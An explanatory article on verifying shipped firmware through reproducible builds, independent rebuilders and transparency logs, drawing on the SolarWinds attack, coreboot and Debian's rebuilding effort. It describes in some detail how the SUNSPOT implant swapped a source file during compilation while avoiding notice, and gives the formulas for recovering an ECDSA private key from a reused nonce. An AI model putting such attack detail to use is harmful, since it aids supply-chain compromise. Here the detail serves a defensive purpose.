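# Reproducible builds and transparency logs for verifying shipped firmware

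## What has to be shown, and what a signature leaves unproved

Reproducible builds and transparency logs are two techniques for checking that the code inside a device is the code its maker claims to have put there. A reproducible build lets anyone repeat the maker's build and get the same file, bit for bit. A transparency log is a public, append-only list, in this case of released files, whose operator cannot alter or remove entries without leaving proof. Both address a weakness in how firmware is normally delivered, as a file of machine code with the maker's digital signature attached. The signature ties the file to the maker but not to any human-readable source code.

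Firmware is software that controls a device's hardware at a low level. According to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, almost all electronic devices contain firmware, stored in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A server has firmware on its main board that starts the machine and loads the operating system. Its network cards, drives and graphics processors also have firmware, which runs on small processors inside them. A firmware image is the file of machine code and data that these processors load before or beneath the operating system. Code that runs there can give false information to all the software above it, including antivirus software.

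### From source code to a signed image

Programmers write firmware as text called source code, mostly in the language C. To build an image from it, a compiler translates each source file into machine code, a linker joins the pieces and any outside libraries into one program, and a packaging tool adds configuration data and a header that the device reads at start-up. Companies usually use a build server, which fetches the current source and runs these steps automatically. The resulting image is a run of bytes without the names and comments that make source code readable. A specialist can slowly work out roughly what the bytes mean, but they are much harder to read than source code.

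Two cryptographic tools let people handle such a file without reading it. A digest is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same result. Two parties with equal digests can therefore take it that they hold the same file. A signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can make for a given digest and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The maker keeps the private key and puts the public key, or its digest, into the device. When an update arrives, the device computes the digest of the new image m and runs this check:

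Verify(public key, SHA-256(m), signature)

If the signature check succeeds, someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, m. The check does not involve the source code. The build can be written as a function B of the source code S, the build environment E (compiler versions, libraries, settings) and the build instructions I. The maker implicitly claims that m = B(S, E, I), where S is the source that the maker has published or reviewed. The device cannot test that claim because it has neither S nor a compiler.

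### Four links

Verification has to show that the code running on a given device was built from a given published source. This claim has four parts, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

1. Source to binary. The published source, when someone builds it, gives this binary. The link fails if the build adds something that the source lacks.
2. Binary to official release. The maker released this binary openly, as the version for everyone. The link fails if a thief signs a binary with the maker's key, or if the maker signs one for a single customer.
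3. Official release to installed image. The image stored in this device is that release. The link fails if someone swaps the image on its way to the device, or if the device still holds an old version with a known flaw.
4. Installed image to running code. The processors execute what the storage holds. NIST's *firmware*, a glossary entry, describes programs that nothing can modify while they run, but many devices copy their firmware into ordinary working memory first, and there an attacker who finds a bug may be able to change it.

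Several techniques are relevant to these links. Rebuilders independently rebuild a published binary from source and report whether the result matches. Provenance is a signed statement of which source, build steps and build system produced a binary. Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes this sequence as starting from a hardware root of trust, the component whose correctness every later check assumes. Measured boot records the digest of each stage before running it. In remote attestation, the device sends a signed report of those digests to an outside party, which compares them with the digests it expects, called reference values.

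| Technique | Source to binary | Binary to official release | Official release to installed image | Installed image to running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | No bearing | Shows that a holder of the maker's key approved the binary | No bearing without a check on the device | No bearing |
| Reproducible build with rebuilders | Tests the link directly | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing |
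| Provenance | Gives the build system's word for the link | Ties the binary to the maker's build system | No bearing | No bearing |
| Transparency log | No bearing | Lists every release in public | Lets an owner look up an image's digest | No bearing |
| Secure boot | No bearing | No bearing | Admits any image with a valid signature, whichever release it is | Checks each stage as it loads |
| Measured boot with remote attestation | No bearing | No bearing | Reports which image the device loaded | Covers the code as loaded, but not later changes in memory |

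Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, combines a signature with a public log entry, so it belongs in two of these rows.

### A compromised build server: SolarWinds, 2020

The SolarWinds attack is a well-documented case of a valid signature on a binary that did not match its source. It involved ordinary software, but the build steps that went wrong are the same for firmware. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders entered the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In October 2019 they tested their ability to insert code by adding empty classes, which are containers with no working code, according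 to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate*.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that SolarWinds brought in, describes how the intruders inserted their code into Orion. They installed a program on the build server, which investigators named SUNSPOT, and set it to start whenever the server did. Every second it looked for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that runs compilations, and when it found one, it read the tool's memory to check whether the job was Orion. If so, it computed the digest of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and continued only if the file was the version the intruders had prepared for, since a mismatch might have broken the build and alerted developers. It then saved the original under another name, put a doctored file in its place before the compiler read it, and restored the original when the build ended. The doctored file also turned off compiler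 warnings around the added lines to keep those warnings out of the build logs.

Anyone who inspected the source before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. The server had computed B(S′, E, I), where S′ differed from S in one file, only during compilation, and everyone downstream assumed the result was B(S, E, I). In a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 14 December 2020, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), SolarWinds said the flaw was not in its source code repository. The company repeated the finding in May 2021, after five months of investigation.

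The added code was a backdoor of almost 4,000 lines, by Microsoft's count, which investigators called SUNBURST. It lay idle for up to two weeks after installation. Then it contacted its operators with traffic that imitated Orion's own, and on their command it could copy and run files, restart the machine or disable system services. FireEye, the security company that uncovered the campaign, reports in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) that the infected component carried SolarWinds' own signature, dated 24 March 2020. More signed updates containing the backdoor followed until May. The attackers did not need to steal the signing key. Microsoft believes they added the code before the final stages of the build, which included signing, so SolarWinds' normal process signed the backdoor along with everything else.

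The published counts measure different things. SolarWinds wrote to about 33,000 Orion customers in December 2020 and said that fewer than 18,000 might have an affected installation, according to a filing quoted in Paganini's *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (2020). By May 2021 SolarWinds was describing 18,000 as the upper limit on customers who had downloaded an affected version. Some of those never installed it, and others ran it on servers without internet access. The company estimated that the intruders had actually hacked fewer than 100 customers, based on its own analysis of a sample of internet name lookups, and GAO reports this as the company's figure. GAO also cites a National Security Council official as saying that the attack compromised nine federal agencies. The 18,000 figure is the relevant one for judging the value of a signature, because up to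 that many customers downloaded a file that would pass any signature check. More than eight months passed between the first known signature and FireEye's call to SolarWinds' chief executive on 12 December 2020.

SolarWinds' remedy was a form of rebuilding. The company said in 2021 that it builds its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results. A later SolarWinds information sheet describes a validation environment, cut off from the internet, that repeats the standard build exactly. An intruder now has to subvert several systems at once to get the same bad result from each. But SolarWinds owns all of them, and its customers must rely on the company's statement that the results agree.

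### Stolen keys and special builds

A thief who copies the private key doesn't need to compromise the build server. The thief can sign a malicious image on another computer and get it to the victim, perhaps by intercepting an update or by handling the device in transit. The device accepts the image because the signature is valid no matter who used the key. The image is not an official release, yet the maker's source, build and published images are all in order, and the maker may not notice the attack. Recovery can also be harder than for ordinary software. If the chip holds the public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, the maker can retire that key only if the designers provided a way to do so.

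An insider doesn't need to steal the signing key, and neither does a government with legal power over the maker. The maker's staff can build an altered image, sign it with the genuine key and have the update server send it to one device, while every other customer gets the ordinary release. Whether governments may demand this is a policy dispute, but the device can't distinguish a build ordered by a government from one made by a rogue employee. Far fewer people hold the evidence than in the SolarWinds attack, where thousands of organisations had a copy of the SUNBURST component and any of them could have analysed it. The altered image may exist only on one device, whose owner has no particular reason to examine it.

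### What each technique would prevent, expose or miss

In the table below, a technique prevents an attack if the device or its installer rejects the bad image, and exposes the attack if someone can discover it from the evidence left behind.

| Technique | Compromised build server | Stolen signing key | Special build for one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, including secure boot | Misses | Misses | Misses |
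| Provenance | Misses: the subverted build system signs the statement | Prevents, if the installer demands provenance and the thief lacks the key for it | Misses: the maker can sign a false statement too |
| Independent rebuilds | Expose | Expose, if a rebuilder obtains the thief's image | Expose, if a rebuilder obtains the target's image |
| Transparency log | Misses: the bad release is in the log as an ordinary one | Exposes, if devices refuse unlogged images and the maker watches the log | Exposes an extra release, if devices refuse unlogged images |
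| Measured boot with remote attestation | Misses: the reference value comes from the bad release | Exposes: the digest matches no release | Exposes, if the reference values do not come from the maker alone |

Rebuilding is the only method in the table that addresses the SolarWinds attack, and only under certain conditions. *Definitions*, from the Reproducible Builds project, calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate identical copies of the output. Two honest runs of an ordinary build often differ, for instance because a tool writes the time into the file, so SUNBURST would have been one difference among many. The second build also has to happen on a different machine, because SUNSPOT would have inserted SUNBURST again on the infected server and the two results could have matched. Someone also has to do the second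 build. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* uses "verified" only for builds that someone has independently reproduced, and treats any result that deviates from the consensus as suspect. Orion's source was not public, so outsiders could not have rebuilt it.

Detecting a special build sent to a single target requires both rebuilders and a transparency log. Rebuilders can test only the files they receive, and the target's image never reaches them. If devices accept only logged images, the digest of the target's image must be public, but a digest doesn't show whether the image is good. A rebuilder who can match every logged digest except one to published source knows which release to investigate. This assumes that the log's operator cannot show the target a different list from everyone else's.

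All these techniques test whether running code corresponds to source code, but none of them shows that the source is harmless. If the intruders had slipped the same 4,000 lines into Orion's repository and past whatever review it had, every rebuild would have contained SUNBURST and all the digests would have matched. A log would have listed the release, and remote attestation would have returned the expected value. An accidental vulnerability in the source would also pass these checks. When all four links are intact, though, whatever reviewers learn about the source also holds for the device, and a backdoor in the source has to be in text they can read.

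## Building firmware so that anyone gets the same bytes

Rebuilding works as a test only if untampered builds of the same source produce identical files. Ordinary build tools write details such as the time of day or the name of the working directory into the output, and developers have to find and remove them one at a time.

Under the Reproducible Builds definition, the same source, environment and instructions must give anyone the same bytes for "all specified artifacts". Artifacts are the files the build is meant to produce, so they include the firmware image but not the log of compiler messages. The distributor chooses the artifacts and decides which features of the environment, E in B(S, E, I), matter. Specifying E down to the processor model and exact directory removes more sources of variation, but every rebuilder then has to match each item, so the project advises distributors to keep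 the list short. The definition also rules out build steps that need a secret such as a private key, because only the key's owner can repeat them. This is awkward for firmware because most images contain a signature.

### From Bitcoin to Debian

Programmers at Cygnus, a company that worked on the GNU compiler and related tools, made reproducible builds in the early 1990s, but later developers forgot most of what they had learned. People suggested the idea to Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, in 2000 and 2007 but got little response. Reproducible Builds' *History* credits Bitcoin with reviving the idea. A corrupted copy of a Bitcoin program could steal its user's money, and in 2011 Bitcoin's developers wrote Gitian, a tool that runs each build inside a virtual machine with a fixed set of software, so several people can build the same program separately and compare results.

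The Tor Browser, which hides its users' locations, followed in 2013. Its developer Mike Perry feared malware that would attack the build process and reach millions of machines in one officially signed update, much as SUNBURST later reached Orion's customers. The Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two* lists the wrapper scripts and build patches needed in addition to Gitian. In one Windows case, the developers had to edit the finished binary directly. In 2014, the Tor Project could still name only Bitcoin and itself as using reproducible builds.

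Debian's effort began on 15 August 2013 with a 45-minute session attended by about thirty people. *Byte-for-byte identical reproducible builds?* (Lunar, 2013) proposed the session and described reproducible builds as a protection against targeted attacks. Within weeks, a volunteer had rebuilt 5,240 Debian packages and found 24% of them reproducible. The project grew into the cross-distribution group that now maintains the definition of reproducible builds. It began testing coreboot, an open-source firmware for PCs and other devices, in June 2015.

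### Why two builds of the same source differ

According to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*, timestamps cause more reproducibility problems than anything else. A compiler inserts the current date wherever the source code specifies it, archive formats store a modification time for every file, and firmware often displays its build date at start-up. The simplest fix is to leave the time out, since a build date is a poor guide to the code's age. If a program needs a date, it can use the source code's date. Debian's developers introduced the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH environment variable for this, which build tools read instead of the clock. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* defines it as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in universal time, and developers commonly set it to the date of the last change in the source repository. The GCC compiler has supported it since version 7.

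U-Boot's *Reproducible builds* gives a firmware example. U-Boot is a boot loader for embedded devices, and anyone who builds it with the variable set to 1672531200 gets a program that announces itself with the date 1 January 2023, whatever the real date. Files that already have a date of their own need slightly different treatment. The formal specification, Reproducible Builds (2015), requires build tools to replace any time t specific to one run of the build with a time no later than the variable, which tools usually do by computing

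t′ = min(t, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH)

Under this rule a source file from 2019 keeps its date, and a file that the build created this morning gets the fixed one.

Setting the computer's clock back before the build is unreliable because long builds vary in duration, so a tool that runs near the end still reads a different time in each run. The libfaketime library gives every program the same invented time, but it breaks any step that relies on time differences, and it caused a reproducibility fault when the Tor Browser's developers combined it with parallel compilation. Setting the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH variable can also cause problems. Bitcoin's build scripts use the date of the latest commit unless the variable is already set, and laanwj (2024), in *guix*, reported mismatches on systems that set it without the user's knowledge.

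Build paths are harder to remove. Compilers write the full path of each source file into the debugging data, so a build in /home/anna/fw differs from one in /home/ben/fw. GCC 8 and Clang 10 added an option, -ffile-prefix-map=OLD=NEW, that replaces the start of every path. However, some programs save their compiler options in the output, including the original path given in this option. The project proposed passing the same instruction through an environment variable, but GCC's maintainers did not want to take input that way (Cascadian, 2020, *setting -fdebug-prefix-map via envvar*). Debian also tried rewriting the paths after compilation, but the files still differed because GCC had stored the strings in a hash table, whose order depends on their original contents. In 2014 Debian's developers settled on the much cruder solution of building every package in an agreed directory.

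File order is a less obvious cause of differences between builds. Most file systems do not guarantee that they will list a directory's files in the same order each time, according to Reproducible Builds' *Stable order for inputs*, and a linker that receives files in a different order lays out the program differently. Sorting the list fixes this only if everyone uses the same sorting rules, which depend on the locale, the setting for a user's language and region. Locales differ, for example, in whether capital letters come before lowercase ones. Reproducible Builds points to the locale named C, which orders text by byte value and exists on every system.

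Host names, user names and domain names end up in the output when a build script records who built the program. No rebuilder will have the same ones, and the device doesn't need them, so developers can delete them or replace them with a constant.

Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in April that some programs written in Rust embed random bytes during compilation as a secret seed, to stop attackers from choosing inputs that slow the program down. Everyone who downloads the binary gets the same seed, so it isn't secret, and the build becomes unrepeatable for little benefit. A program that needs a secret seed can generate one when it starts. Builds can also pick up random values by accident, such as the random names that tools give to temporary source files, which then appear in the debugging data.

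Parallelism causes intermittent differences between builds. A build server compiles many files at once, and the order in which they finish depends on how busy each processor core is. If a later step joins the results in that order, the output can change from build to build. Sorting the results first prevents this. Two builds can also match by luck. From February 2022 until August 2023, the packaging tool of Arch Linux, another volunteer distribution, had a fault in how it separated out debugging data, and many packages matched after several attempts.

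Changes in the compiler, the linker or a library can alter the machine code even when the source stays the same. The build machine's processor can also alter it if the build scripts turn on optimisations for whatever model they detect, as Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* notes. Developers deal with this by pinning every tool and outside component to an exact version, preferably with its digest. Without pinning, someone rebuilding the firmware a year later gets newer tools and a different file.

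### Recording the environment and locating a difference

Pinning helps outsiders only if they know the versions. Debian's answer was a new file type, .buildinfo, which the package builder produces automatically and Debian keeps alongside the binary. A shortened one for an invented package looks like this:

```
Source: bootloader
Version: 1.4-2
Checksums-Sha256:
 9f2c...e1 1048576 bootloader_1.4-2_arm64.deb
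Build-Architecture: arm64
Build-Path: /build/bootloader-1.4
Installed-Build-Depends:
 binutils (= 2.44-3),
 gcc-14 (= 14.2.0-19),
 ...
Environment:
 LANG="C.UTF-8"
 SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH="1672531200"
```

A rebuilder installs the listed versions from Debian's archive of old packages, creates the directory, sets the variables, builds, and compares the result's SHA-256 digest with the one in the file. The list is only the original builder's account of the environment, but a matching digest confirms that it was sufficient to repeat the build. Arch Linux has put a similar file inside each package since 2016. Rebuilding this way works best for distributions that also package their own compilers and libraries, as Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition* notes, because a machine can then reinstall the whole environment from the record. A firmware maker who uses a chip vendor's private compiler can write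 an equally exact list, but outsiders can't obtain the compiler.

If the digests differ, the rebuilder needs to find out where the files differ. A plain byte comparison is nearly useless for firmware because images usually hold compressed files, and one changed byte before compression can change all the compressed data after it. Lunar wrote a tool in 2014, now called diffoscope, that unpacks both files layer by layer, converts their contents to readable text where it can (machine code becomes a listing of instructions), and shows the differences side by side. A companion tool, disorderfs, deliberately varies the order in which the file system lists files to the build. If sorted and reverse-sorted listings produce different results, some build step depends on file order.

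Diffoscope shows where two builds differ, but not always why. In 2025 a Debian maintainer could not get a disk utility called duperemove to build reproducibly, and diffoscope's output ran to 24,000 lines. Clobus, in *Need Help with duperemove in Debian*, suggested disorderfs and the C locale. A developer known as kpcyrd traced the fault to the order in which the linker joined the compiled files. Two files had changed places, which altered thousands of instructions. Lamb (2025), in *Need Help with duperemove in Debian*, explained that the build tool GNU Make had listed the files in locale order, and that some file names contained characters that locales sort differently. Lamb proposed adding `sort` to one line.

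### Two faults in coreboot

Coreboot replaces the start-up firmware that PC makers normally supply. Its image contains a small file system, CBFS, which holds the program stages that set up the hardware, a copy of the build configuration, and one or more payloads, which coreboot starts once the hardware is ready. 3mdeb, a company that builds coreboot images for PC Engines' apu boards, published its images as binaries, and users wanted to confirm that they came from the source. The straightforward way to check is to build the same version and compare digests, but when 3mdeb tried this, the digests differed.

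Some of the differing bytes were in the stored configuration file, which in older releases contained the domain, host and user name of the machine that did the build. The firmware never used these names. 3mdeb compiled each build in a new Docker container, which is an isolated environment. Docker gives each new container a random host name, so the bytes changed every time, even on one computer.

The images still differed after that. 3mdeb compared the files inside CBFS and found that only iPXE, a payload for starting a computer over a network, was changing. It traced the difference to a single variable in iPXE's build file, which it could override from the command line. Repeated builds then gave identical images, but the company did not yet call them reproducible because its scripts fetched some payloads from the newest state of a development branch. Anyone who built the same release after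 the next change to that branch would get a different image. A test that built the release twice in one afternoon would have missed this problem. As a last fix, 3mdeb specified a fixed version for every payload.

The other case came from the Reproducible Builds project's own tests, which in June 2015 reported six coreboot images as unreproducible, two for A-Trend boards and four for Google boards. Georgi (2015), in *coreboot reproducible builds almost there*, explained the cause within a day. One test build ran under the Swiss French locale, fr_CH, which places the underscore before the letters and so sorts A_TREND before AAEON. In the usual C locale, A_TREND comes after ASUS because the underscore has a higher byte value (95) than S (83). Coreboot keeps a copy of its configuration in the image, so a change in the order of the board list changes the bytes. Georgi submitted one patch to fix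 the sorting and another to store less of the configuration.

### 151 images out of 151

The project still builds coreboot's development version every week. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* reports that all 151 images that built in the run dated 9 November 2026 were reproducible. That run used source last changed on 28 September. The images ranged from 256 KiB to 256 MiB, and most were for Google devices.

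The script builds each image twice. The second build has a different host name, program search path and default file permissions, and a false kernel version. It uses the Estonian locale instead of the British one, which is a good test of sorting because Estonian puts Z soon after S. The two builds' time zones are 26 hours apart, so the local date also differs. All 151 images passed.

However, both builds have the same processor type, kind of file system and user name, and the project lists varying the actual date as unfinished work. The test also builds the images without payloads, where 3mdeb found two of its three faults. Both builds use the same compiler on the same system, so the test does not vary the toolchain. Coreboot reduces the risk of toolchain differences by compiling its own toolchain from pinned sources, including GCC 15.2.0, and publishes the sources' SHA-256 digests. But the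 test can't show that a toolchain compiled on someone else's computer would produce the same images, or that the compiler has not been tampered with.

The test also compares two fresh builds with each other, not with the firmware on any Chromebook, so it does not check a shipped image. The result is good evidence that coreboot's code and build scripts no longer add the kinds of variation tested, a necessary condition for such a check. Outside checking has started for OpenWrt, an open-source system for routers. In July, Reproducible Builds (2026) announced a public page of verification rebuilds for OpenWrt's packages and firmware images.

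### Signatures inside the image

A shipped firmware image usually consists of the firmware m followed by its signature σ = Sign(d, SHA-256(m)), where d is the maker's private key. A rebuilder can produce m but not σ, so the rebuilt file never matches the complete shipped image.

Lending out the key is obviously unacceptable, and even that might not be enough. As Wheeler (2026), in *Bug#1137357*, pointed out, several signature schemes also use a nonce, a random number that the signer must use only once, so an identical signature needs the same nonce too. Keeping the nonce for a later rebuild is dangerous. In ECDSA, a widely used scheme, a signature on a digest h includes the number

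s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

where k is the nonce, r is a public value computed from k, and n is a public constant. If the second build turns out slightly different and the maker signs it with the same nonce, there are two equations with the same k, r and d. Anyone can then solve them:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod n, and d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r mod n

A maker who keeps nonces to reproduce signatures can expose the private key d with a single imperfect build. Some makers also keep the key in a hardware module that will not release it, and the module will eventually fail.

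Rebuilders have to handle the signature separately, and Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* describes three ways to do it. They can strip σ from the published image and compare the rest with m, use a comparison tool that skips the signature, or copy σ from the published image into the right place in their own build and compare the complete files. According to kpcyrd, whom Wheeler quotes, copying has become the preferred approach, with the maker building an unsigned file, signing it elsewhere, and then running a second build step that only joins the file and signature. Anyone can repeat that step without the key. The rebuilder can also run the device's own check on the rebuilt file. If the published signature is valid for the rebuilder's m, the maker signed exactly those bytes.

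Stripping and skipping are more delicate because a mistake in choosing which bytes to ignore could hide a real difference. An attacker could put data in an area that the tool ignores but the device reads. The project therefore asks for tools that are very easy to audit. In some systems, the signature also affects behaviour. On Android, according to *Clarify Android/apk situation in docs/embedded-signatures/*, an app can find out who signed another app and grant it more privileges. A device that unlocks debugging functions for images signed with a test key would have the same problem, and comparing images after stripping their signatures would miss it.

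### Data for one device and closed files

Flash memory often holds serial numbers, network addresses, calibration values and keys next to the firmware. 3mdeb suggests reading the image out of a board and comparing it with known images to detect tampering, but this works only if the per-device data sits in a separate region that the comparison can leave out. Removing such data from the published artifact can also stop software from working. When Arch Linux made a reproducible Docker image in April 2026, its developers had to strip the package manager's keys, so the package manager does not work until the user restores them. A device maker can similarly leave keys out by shipping the same image to everyone and having each device create its own keys on first start, outside the region that holds the code.

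Closed files are a more serious limit. Many images that people describe as open contain binary files from a chip maker, known as blobs. Coreboot images for recent Intel processors, for example, normally include Intel's own code for setting up the memory, which Intel supplies without source. The build script copies a blob b into the image as it is, so the function is really

m = B(S, b, E, I)

A matching rebuild proves that the image contains exactly the blob b. Two customers can therefore confirm that they received the same blob, and nobody can secretly replace it in one image. But the rebuild doesn't show what b does or what source it came from, and any backdoor in b would be reproduced along with it.

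Whether a build that includes a binary blob counts as reproducible depends partly on the definition. The Reproducible Builds project's wording does not forbid treating a blob as an input like any other. Participants at the project's 2025 summit discussed this gap, and the notes in *Collaborative Working Sessions* include a suggestion that humans should be able to verify the inputs. For firmware, reporting the share of the image that comes from readable source, and which processor runs the rest, is more informative than calling the whole image reproducible or not.

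### Checking kernel modules without signatures

Signatures can also occur deep inside an image, where they are much harder to strip. Many devices, including most home routers, run Linux as part of their firmware. Much of the Linux kernel comes as modules, separate files of driver code that the kernel loads when needed, and a kernel that enforces module signing loads only those with a valid signature. By default, each build creates a new key pair, puts the public key into the kernel and signs every module with the private key, which is not needed afterwards. This is convenient and fairly safe, but it gives each build a different public key and thousands of different signatures. Using one permanent key instead would prevent outsiders from repeating the build. Developers raised the problem on the Reproducible Builds mailing list in May 2023.

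In September 2024 kpcyrd asked for a different mechanism, and repeated the request that December in *CONFIG_MODULE_SIG and the unreproducible Linux Kernel* (kpcyrd, 2024). The build would compute the digest of every module and put the list of allowed digests inside the kernel, which needs no key. Weißschuh had just written such a mechanism. Weißschuh, in *[PATCH v3 9/9] module*, describes an early form that takes 32 bytes per module, or about 200 KiB for a distribution's 6,000 modules. The mechanism creates a circular dependency, because the build normally needs a finished kernel before it can complete the modules, and now the kernel also needs the modules' digests. Weißschuh's scripts break it by building the kernel almost to the end, then building the modules, and then adding the digests to the kernel.

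The current version, Weißschuh (2026), in *[PATCH v5 00/14] module*, stores only one digest, made by hashing the modules' digests together in pairs until one remains. Each module comes with the digests that connect it to that final value, about 13 if there are 6,000 modules. When the kernel loads a module, it recomputes the final digest and rejects the module if the result differs from the stored one.

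James Bottomley, a kernel developer, objected that none of this was necessary, because a rebuilder can strip the signatures before comparing (Bottomley (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/9] module*). He added, as quoted in kpcyrd (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/9] module*, that a stricter reading would make every kernel for secure boot unreproducible, because such a kernel has to be signed too. His argument is sound for a single file. Engelen (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/9] module* replied that the trouble starts when module signatures end up inside larger things such as disk images. A rebuilder would have to unpack the image, remove thousands of signatures and compare what remains. A later reply in *[PATCH v3 0/9] module* noted that existing rebuild tools treat a package's contents as opaque and have no special rules for the kernel. For firmware, where the modules may sit in a compressed file system inside a signed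 image, Engelen's point seems stronger.

Copying the signatures in is possible but laborious. A contributor to *Looking for feedback on CONFIG_MODULE_HASHES for Linux* estimated that the maintainers would have to repeat the process for every kernel update, and that any reproducibility fault would then block the update. In the same discussion, Bernhard M. (2025) welcomed the chance to stop signing openSUSE's 5,289 modules individually outside its build, and Bastian wanted the patches so that Debian's kernel builds could be reproducible again. Arch Linux, Proxmox and NixOS have also expressed interest.

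Linux had not adopted the proposal when Weißschuh last reported on it. The fifth version, which he posted on 5 May 2026, was not yet compatible with IMA, the kernel's system for measuring and checking files. On 19 May he told a reviewer that he was busy with other work and would turn next to the outstanding comments on his build changes. If Linux accepts the patches, modules that a user or device maker builds separately will still need signatures, since their digests are not in the kernel, and secure boot will still require a signature on the kernel itself. A rebuilder will then have one outer signature to copy, in a known place, instead of thousands inside the file system.

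## Independent rebuilds, and the compiler and machines they rely on

Reproducible firmware helps a device's owner only once someone other than the maker rebuilds it and compares the result. A rebuild before installation can block a bad file, but if it happens months later, customers can only learn from it what they have been running.

Few owners will compile their own firmware, so most would have to rely on rebuilders who publish their results. An attacker would then need to corrupt those rebuilders as well as the maker. Linux distributions have the most experience with this arrangement, since they ship tens of thousands of packages from public source. Their rebuilding software, rebuilderd, also rebuilds OpenWrt's firmware images to verify them.

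### How rebuilderd checks a package

kpcyrd started writing rebuilderd in 2019. It watches a distribution's package repository, rebuilds each binary package and publishes the outcome. A central program keeps the package list and the queue, and one or more workers, which can be separate machines, do the building. Each distribution has its own build tools, so the workers call a different backend for each. Debian's public instance, reproduce.debian.net, has run since late 2024. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, describes its tools, and a check goes roughly as follows.

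1. The central program reads the index of Debian's download server and queues the packages it has not yet checked.
2. A worker takes a package and fetches its .buildinfo file.
3. A tool called debrebuild reads the recorded versions from that file. Two helper programs, debootsnap and mmdebstrap, set up a small Debian system with those versions.
4. Inside that system, which is isolated from the rest of the machine, Debian's usual build tool compiles the source.
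5. The worker compares the new package with the one on the download server. An exact match counts as GOOD and any other outcome as BAD, and diffoscope can then show where the two files differ.

According to *rebuilderd release and DiVOC Arch Linux Rebuilding workshop*, early versions did not sign these results and relied on an encrypted web connection instead. Instances now issue signed statements that other programs can check.

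Step 3 has a small gap because .buildinfo files identify installed packages by version, not digest. In October 2025 Felix Moessbauer of Siemens told the Reproducible Builds mailing list that he had found Debian source packages with the same name and version but different checksums. According to Reproducible Builds' summary, the .buildinfo file does not always identify which packages the original build used.

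A BAD result is only weak evidence of an attack, although a GOOD result is strong evidence against one. kpcyrd warns in *rebuilderd* that a failed rebuild is more likely to come from an unrepeatable build process than from tampering. A real backdoor would therefore appear as one failure among hundreds, and someone would have to read the diffoscope report to notice it.

### Debian's figures, and what each test measures

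Debian has two public tests of reproducibility. In the first, which has run since 2015, the project builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions, much as it does with coreboot, and compares the results. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team calls this a stress test (Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*). The second, reproduce.debian.net, copies the original build conditions as closely as it can and compares its result with the file that users download. Gevers points out that this second test answers the users' question, though some developers regard it as the easy one.

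A package that records its build directory can fail the stress test and still pass on reproduce.debian.net, which rebuilds in the original directory. Another package might pass the stress test but fail on reproduce.debian.net, for instance if Debian's build machine had something installed that the .buildinfo file left out. Only a comparison with the shipped file could reveal a backdoor inserted during the build, like SUNBURST, since two fresh builds on clean machines would both lack it.

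Levsen gave these figures for reproduce.debian.net on 9 May 2026. Forky is Debian's next release, and trixie is the current one.

| Packages | Rebuilt identically | Source packages marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| forky, shared by all processor types | 98.3% | 419 |
| forky, amd64 (Intel and AMD) | 97.2% | 512 |
| forky, arm64 | 97.7% | 408 |
| forky, ppc64el (IBM Power) | 91.1% | 531 |
| forky, riscv64 | 91.6% | 338 |
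| trixie, amd64 | 95.6% | 803 |

The riscv64 row has the fewest bad packages but one of the lowest percentages, which suggests many of its packages were still waiting for a rebuild. The stress test gave a lower figure for forky on amd64. An undated overview by Reproducible Builds lists 36,485 packages (95.4%) as reproducible, 1,256 as unreproducible, and 353 as failing to build.

Levsen's talk included a sample computer on which 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible, making it 97.35% reproducible. An attacker would still need to compromise only one of those 60 packages, provided that it runs with enough privileges.

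### Debian's rule and its exceptions

Debian's policy had said since 2017 that packages should build reproducibly, which left the work to willing maintainers. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced on 10 May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" and that enforcement had begun the day before. Developers upload new versions to a section called unstable. Once those versions pass a set of checks, a program moves them to testing, which eventually becomes the next release. The program now holds back any new package that reproduce.debian.net cannot reproduce, and any update that would make a reproducible package in testing unreproducible.

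Packages that were never reproducible can stay, because the release team doesn't yet consider the fault serious enough to remove them. The rule therefore only stops the list from growing. Levsen has asked whether Debian should aim for zero unreproducible packages in its main section in the release after forky.

Maintainers can request an exception by filing a bug that explains why they cannot fix the problem. The release team can also ignore results for particular processor types, and in May it exempted the small packages that the installer uses. In June, Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that rebuilders could reproduce the installer itself for the first time.

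The team publishes its overrides in a file, and the copy from late November 2026 is a good guide to the difficult cases. Debian has kept a standing exception for the Linux kernel since 27 June. Most of the other exceptions covered one version of one package and lapsed when that version reached testing. They included GCC 13, 15 and 16, the binutils package (which contains the linker), Python 3.15 and several versions of the Java development kit. Many entries give no reason beyond a reference to a chat channel. According to the GCC 13 entry, the rebuild failed because the package did not list everything it needed.

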